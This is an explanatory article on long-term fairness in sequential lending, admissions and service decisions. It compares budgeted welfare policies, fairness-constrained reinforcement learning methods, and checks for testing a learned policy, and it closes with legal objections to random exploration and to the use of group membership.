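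Under-acceptance and over-acceptance differ even more in their long-run effects. If qualified people are at least as likely to stay qualified as unqualified people are to become so, under-acceptance leads to equality from almost any starting point. But it never raises the institution's long-run utility and may lower it, because fewer people end up qualified. Any such loss lasts as long as the level of qualification stays lower. Over-acceptance may fail to bring equality, but when it succeeds, the institution's long-run utility is at least as high as it would be without the constraint.

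A limited budget can reverse the case for helping people who are behind. *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, 2025) models a planner who can help only a few people at each step. People who receive help gain welfare, and those who are better off gain more. Everyone else loses welfare, and those who are worse off lose more. A Rawlsian policy, named after the philosopher John Rawls, helps those in greatest need, while a utilitarian policy here maximizes the immediate gain.

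Suppose the planner can help one person in ten at each step. A person who is helped gains 15 to 20 points, and a person who is not loses 1 to 1.5. The utilitarian policy ends up always helping the same person, who gains 20 points per step while the other nine lose 1.5 each, so average welfare grows by 0.65 per step. The Rawlsian policy lifts everyone to a level where those who go without help lose only 1 point, so average welfare grows by (20 − 9)/10 = 1.1 per step.

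This depends on Wu and colleagues' survival condition, which implies that some policy can keep everybody's welfare from falling below zero. When no policy can prevent everyone from falling below zero, the utilitarian policy does better in the long run. The ranking also changes if better-off people lose more without help, and the policies tie if everyone loses the same amount.

In a simulation with starting incomes from an American household survey, the Rawlsian policy did worse at first but overtook the utilitarian one after a few hundred steps. Choosing people at random reached the same long-run average as the Rawlsian policy, though more slowly. The benefit therefore comes from not neglecting anyone for long. Jabbari and Wang's model has no budget limit, so it can't show when a bank is spreading its loans too thinly.

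### Setting the tolerance

A particular bank can't learn much about its own price from the worst case. A decision-maker needs to estimate the price at several tolerances, using its own population, planning horizon and discount factor. It should also check which tolerances it can meet, and when. If its decisions can narrow a 20-point gap by only 1 point a year, it can't meet a 5-point tolerance in the first year, but it could meet a limit that falls by 1 point a year and reaches 5 points after 15 years.

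Tolerating more disparity doesn't always cost the lender less. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated a threshold for the weight on the worse-off group's rejection rate. Below that threshold, some fairer policy would cost the lender no more. A default lowered a credit score by 150 points. When repayment raised it by 37.5, 75 or 150 points, the threshold was about 0.09, 0.19 or 0.27 respectively. At those weights, the cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 620, 580 or 550, while the cut-off for white applicants stayed the same. These results cover only one change in the population.

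When the goal was equal rejection rates instead, the lender raised the cut-off for white applicants, and its loss was lowest when it gave fairness no weight. Before choosing a fairness target, the decision-maker should therefore check whether the policy would meet it by granting more loans or by denying more.

Some borrowers also bear early losses. Suppose the bank lends to 100 people in the disadvantaged group who each have a 75% chance of repaying. With the example's numbers, the bank loses 25 in total, and the group's average score rises by 0.25 points. But 25 of those people default, lose 2 points each, and get no more loans under the first investment policy. The group's average improves partly at their expense. The bank could reduce this harm by offering smaller first loans or by not excluding people after one default, though both would delay its own recovery.

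The bank may not collect the later profits, because a borrower whose score improves can move to a competitor. A lender that expects this has less reason to invest, even if it would benefit borrowers and lenders as a whole. A public guarantee against early defaults could restore the incentive, but taxpayers would bear part of the loss.

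## Testing a learned policy before it is used

A lender that has trained a policy knows only how the policy performs under the assumptions used in training. Before using it on real applicants, the lender can run a series of checks. Most need only a simulator, and the last uses records of past decisions.

### Start with rules that need no training

The lender should first compare the policy with simple rules, such as accepting everyone, refusing everyone, giving everyone the same chance of acceptance or using a single cut-off. It should also compare it with a policy trained only for profit. If one of these does as well, the fairness method has added nothing.

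In Valdrighi and colleagues' recidivism test, FOCOPS finished all ten runs with a balance of 1,000.0, the same balance every method started with. Every release on bail changes the balance, so the policy almost certainly jailed everybody. A rule that denied everyone bail would have given the same result without training. Jailing is the correct decision only for people who would reoffend, so the policy's disparity of 0.13 was probably just the difference between the groups' reoffending rates.

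In the same test, ELBERT-PO had a larger disparity than unconstrained PPO (0.12 versus 0.09) and a lower reward. Comparing fairness methods only with one another would not have shown this.

### Report measures that the policy wasn't trained on

A policy can reduce one disparity by increasing another. The earlier tests of A-PPO in lending showed that the gap in approval rates can stay small while the gap in credit scores grows. The lender should therefore report at least the largest per-step disparity, the gap in totals over the whole period and the gap in people's circumstances at the end. It should also report each group's results, because a gap can close when both groups become worse off.

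### Vary the horizon and the random seed

A short test can miss a gap that grows slowly. In Hu and Zhang's experiments, fairness deteriorated over time in models with no fairness constraint or only a static one, so such a model could pass a one-round test but fail a longer one.

Training also depends on chance, because a learner starts from random settings and sees a random sequence of applicants. Suppose five training runs produce policies with disparities of 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.30. A lender that trains only once has an 80% chance of getting one of the four good policies. If it then tests that policy ten times, it will get similar results each time and won't learn that one training run in five fails badly. The lender has to repeat the training as well as the test, and report the worst run along with the average.

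### Change the assumed dynamics

Zhang and colleagues showed that the same constraint can narrow or widen a gap depending on how people respond to decisions. A lender that is unsure how borrowers will respond should rerun its trained policy in simulators where loans help borrowers less than it assumed, have no effect on them, or harm them.

A small change in the assumptions can be enough to reverse a result. Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement*, studied several institutions, such as universities, that choose from the same pool of applicants. Each institution wants high scores and a minority share of admissions close to a target. It maximises

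average score of those admitted − λ × (minority share of admissions − target)²

where λ is the weight on fairness. Admitting more minority applicants encourages others to apply in later rounds. A simple version of this effect is

new share of applicants = old share + η × (share of admissions − old share)

where η sets how quickly the pool changes.

Suppose minority applicants make up 20% of the pool, the target is 40%, and scores have the same distribution in both groups. The minority's share of admissions would be 20% if the institution cared only about scores and 40% if it cared only about the target. The best compromise is in between, say 30%. With η = 0.1, the minority's share of applicants then rises to 21%. The compromise is always between the current share and the target, so the pool keeps moving towards 40%. Puranik and colleagues proved that applications and admissions both converge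 to the target in their version of this model.

Puranik and colleagues then assumed that only some of the people admitted become role models who influence later applicants. Suppose 30% of those admitted belong to the minority, but only 15% of the role models do. The minority's share of applicants then falls to 20 + 0.1 × (15 − 20) = 19.5%, even though the institutions favour minority applicants. In their simulations with role models, institutions acting separately could cause the number of minority applicants to decline steadily, while a centralised version of the policy could reverse the decline.

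Simulating a single institution can also miss the effects of competition. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants belong to the minority, and three institutions admit 200 people each. If the two most popular institutions reach the 40% target, they admit 80 minority applicants each. That leaves 40, so the third institution can't get above 20%, whatever its policy.

### Let people leave

People may stop using a service that treats them badly, but most simulators keep the same people in the population throughout. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) models two ways that decisions can affect whether people stay. In the first, people are more likely to leave when decisions about their group are less accurate, as when speech recognition often misunderstands them. In the second, people are more likely to stay when acceptances in their group go to qualified rather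 than unqualified members.

Raab, Boczar and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Participation via Sequential Policies*, showed how such departures can mislead an organisation that keeps retraining. In one of their examples, the share of a group that takes part is

1 / (1 + exp[20 × (0.62 − accuracy)])

At 70% accuracy, 83% of the group takes part. At 60%, only 40% does.

The table applies this formula to a hypothetical service with 100 potential users in each group. The service can raise its accuracy for one group by a point if it lowers its accuracy for the other by a point. Each update is computed as if the same people will keep using the service.

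| Accuracy, groups 1 and 2 | Users, groups 1 and 2 | Correct predictions | Correct predictions the service expects after its next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72%, 68% | 88, 77 | 115.7 | 116.1 |
| 76%, 64% | 94, 60 | 110.0 | 111.3 |
| 80%, 60% | 97, 40 | 102.0 | – |

Group 1 has more users, so improving accuracy for that group always looks worthwhile. But each update drives away members of group 2, and the total number of users falls. The participation gap between the groups grows from 11 to 57 percentage points.

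Raab and colleagues propose an algorithm that accounts for these departures. It estimates how a small change in policy would affect both accuracy and participation, then looks for the most useful change that also removes at least a set fraction of any disparity above the tolerance. In experiments based on American census data and film ratings, it always reached a policy that met the fairness limit and that no small change could improve. Two methods that ignored some or all of the effects on participation rarely reached such a policy.

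Raab and colleagues chose the starting points and participation settings to produce a variety of outcomes, so their experiments show that ignoring departures can cause failure, but not how often it would. They also simulated people's responses. In one experiment with three income groups, disparity rose for a while before it fell, and Raab and colleagues warn that large violations may last for many steps. To use their method, an organisation would also have to estimate the effects of small policy changes by trying them on its users.

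A lender can let people in its own simulator stop applying for loans, and measure disparity among everyone eligible, including those who have stopped. The simulator should also let people adapt in other ways, for example by paying to improve their scores.

### Check combinations of characteristics

Equal averages can hide large differences within groups. Suppose a bank approves 80% of white men, 20% of Black men, 20% of white women and 80% of Black women, and the four groups are the same size. Men and women both have an approval rate of 50%, as do white and Black applicants, so testing sex and race separately would show no disparity.

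Gohar and colleagues found that long-term studies mostly look at one characteristic at a time, so there is little evidence on how often this happens. Testing every combination of characteristics is difficult because the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 subgroups, so a sample of 10,000 applicants would average fewer than ten people per subgroup. A lender has to decide in advance which combinations matter most and collect enough data on them.

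### Estimate the results from past decisions

All these tests depend on a simulator, which may be wrong. Records of past decisions can provide a separate check, but the lender should first compare them with the population it serves. For example, Lee and colleagues suggest comparing the share of women in the data with their share in the country. They also recommend asking how well each recorded feature measures what it is meant to.

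The lender can then use importance sampling, which gives more weight to past decisions that the new policy would make more often than the old one did. If the old policy approved a type of applicant 20% of the time and the new one would approve them 40% of the time, each approval gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 and each refusal gets 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Gohar and colleagues describe two studies that used this method to estimate the delayed effects of decisions.

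For a series of decisions about the same person, these weights must be multiplied together, so long histories are much less informative. In this example, the average squared weight is 0.2 × 2² + 0.8 × 0.75² = 1.25 for one decision and 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3, for ten. This means 10,000 histories of ten decisions provide roughly as much information as 1,100 histories collected under the new policy. With 50 decisions, the average squared weight is about 70,000, so 10,000 histories provide less information than a single new one.

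Past records can show a mistake in the first few steps of a simulation but rarely confirm a result far into the future. They also contain no information about decisions the old policy never made. Valdrighi and colleagues note that learning by trial and error may be infeasible when decisions have serious consequences, but they leave to future work a version of SELLF that learns from historical data.

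If the policy passes all these checks, the lender can run it alongside the existing one without acting on its decisions. That would reveal software errors and unexpected kinds of applicants, but not how people respond to the new policy. To learn that, the lender needs to run a real trial, which should start small and have a fixed rule for when to stop.

### How far published comparisons agree

A lender needs these tests even if it chooses the method with the best published results, because those results don't always agree. For example, studies disagree on whether A-PPO earns more than unconstrained PPO in lending. Yu and colleagues found that it earned more, the study that introduced Bisimulator found that it earned less, and Valdrighi and colleagues found almost no difference.

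Results for ELBERT-PO and A-PPO are more consistent in lending. ELBERT-PO had the smaller disparity in the tests by Xu and colleagues, in the Bisimulator study and in the main test by Valdrighi and colleagues. But its disparity was only about one percentage point smaller in the Bisimulator study, and both methods left a large disparity in the Valdrighi test. A-PPO had the smaller disparity in the recidivism and school-admission environments.

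Several differences between the studies could explain these results:

- **The environment.** Xu and colleagues made two of the three problems used by Yu and colleagues harder.
- **The available information.** Valdrighi and colleagues let A-PPO and ELBERT-PO see repayment outcomes only for accepted people, whereas the original versions used everyone's outcomes.
- **The measure of disparity.** For vaccination, some studies compare the number of vaccinations per infection, while others compare the two communities' health.
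- **The choice of settings.** Valdrighi and colleagues report each method's most profitable setting among those that met the tolerance. If none did, they report the setting with the lowest disparity.

The rule for choosing settings can make similar methods look very different. With a tolerance of 0.05, the rule picks the most profitable acceptable setting for a method whose lowest disparity is 0.049, but the fairest setting for a method whose lowest disparity is 0.051, however much profit that setting gives up. Plotting reward against disparity for every setting would avoid this problem.

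A fair comparison would give every method the same environment, information and number of tuning attempts. Gohar and colleagues list benchmarks for comparing methods as one of the field's open problems.

### Evidence from real decisions

Yu, Valdrighi, Puranik, Raab, Lee, Hu, Zhang and their colleagues all tested their methods in simulation. Some started from real credit scores, exam results or census records but simulated how people changed or responded. None of these studies used a learned policy to make real decisions and then measured whether the gap between groups narrowed.

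PowerED, the programme to reduce opioid misuse, came closer because a learning algorithm decided which calls real patients received, but the fairness method it inspired learns from stored records. Banks and online services may use similar methods without publishing the results, but the published evidence discussed here doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes real decisions fairer over time.

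One reason may be the amount of data required. Gohar and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as data-intensive and often unsuitable for real-world use. Another reason is that a trial would mean experimenting on people who need a loan, a job or medical treatment.

### Objections to random decisions

Many methods learn by making some decisions at random, so two people with identical records may be treated differently. Lee and colleagues argue that this could make reinforcement learning more legally problematic than ordinary prediction models. They are most concerned when decisions have serious consequences, when similar people must receive similar treatment, or when there are too few decisions for the learner to improve in time.

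American anti-discrimination and fair-lending law has traditionally focused on a model's inputs. Inputs reveal less about a learning system, which can make different decisions from the same information. Lee and colleagues also think that random differences in treatment could break European anti-discrimination law in some cases. Even a lawful policy might seem unfair to customers. Lee and colleagues cite research in which people's views of random procedures depended partly on how familiar the randomising method was.

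Their main reply is to explore randomly only among applicants whom the bank would neither clearly accept nor clearly refuse. This gives loans to some people whom the bank would otherwise have refused, but it still treats similar people differently. If the bank has a fixed budget, those loans may also take the place of loans to other applicants.

Lee and colleagues also describe a rule that doesn't involve chance. The bank approves an applicant if the top of the margin of error is above the cut-off:

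estimated chance of repaying + margin of error > cut-off

With an 80% cut-off, an applicant at 74% ± 9 points gets a loan because the top of the range is above the cut-off, but one at 74% ± 2 points doesn't. The bank would have to explain why it lends to the applicant it knows less about. People with the same record get the same decision as long as the model doesn't change.

### Objections to using group membership

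The lending policies in Yu et al. and Valdrighi et al. take the applicant's group as an input. If the groups are racial, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act would probably bar a lender from using these policies in their present form. Lee et al. also warn that temporarily unfair decisions may conflict with anti-discrimination rules, even if the long-term outcome is fair.

They argue that exploring uncertain cases differs from affirmative action because it responds to a lack of data and doesn't favour a group as such. This argument is weaker if the model uses group membership, which their applicant data include, because the margin of error can then depend directly on a person's group. Removing group membership from the model would help, but other information, such as a postcode, might still reveal it.

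A lender could also use group membership only to measure disparity during training and leave it out of the final policy. Training versions with and without group membership and comparing their profit and disparity would show the effect of leaving it out. Another option is to change people's circumstances instead of the decision rule. *Designing Long term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* suggests that measures such as subsidies can make it possible for a policy to be fair in both the short and long term.

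Lee and colleagues consider the legal status of reinforcement learning in credit and insurance unclear. They refer to the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Fair Housing Act and to Britain's Equality Act, but they don't claim that their methods comply with them. A lender would therefore need advice on the law where it operates before starting even a small trial.
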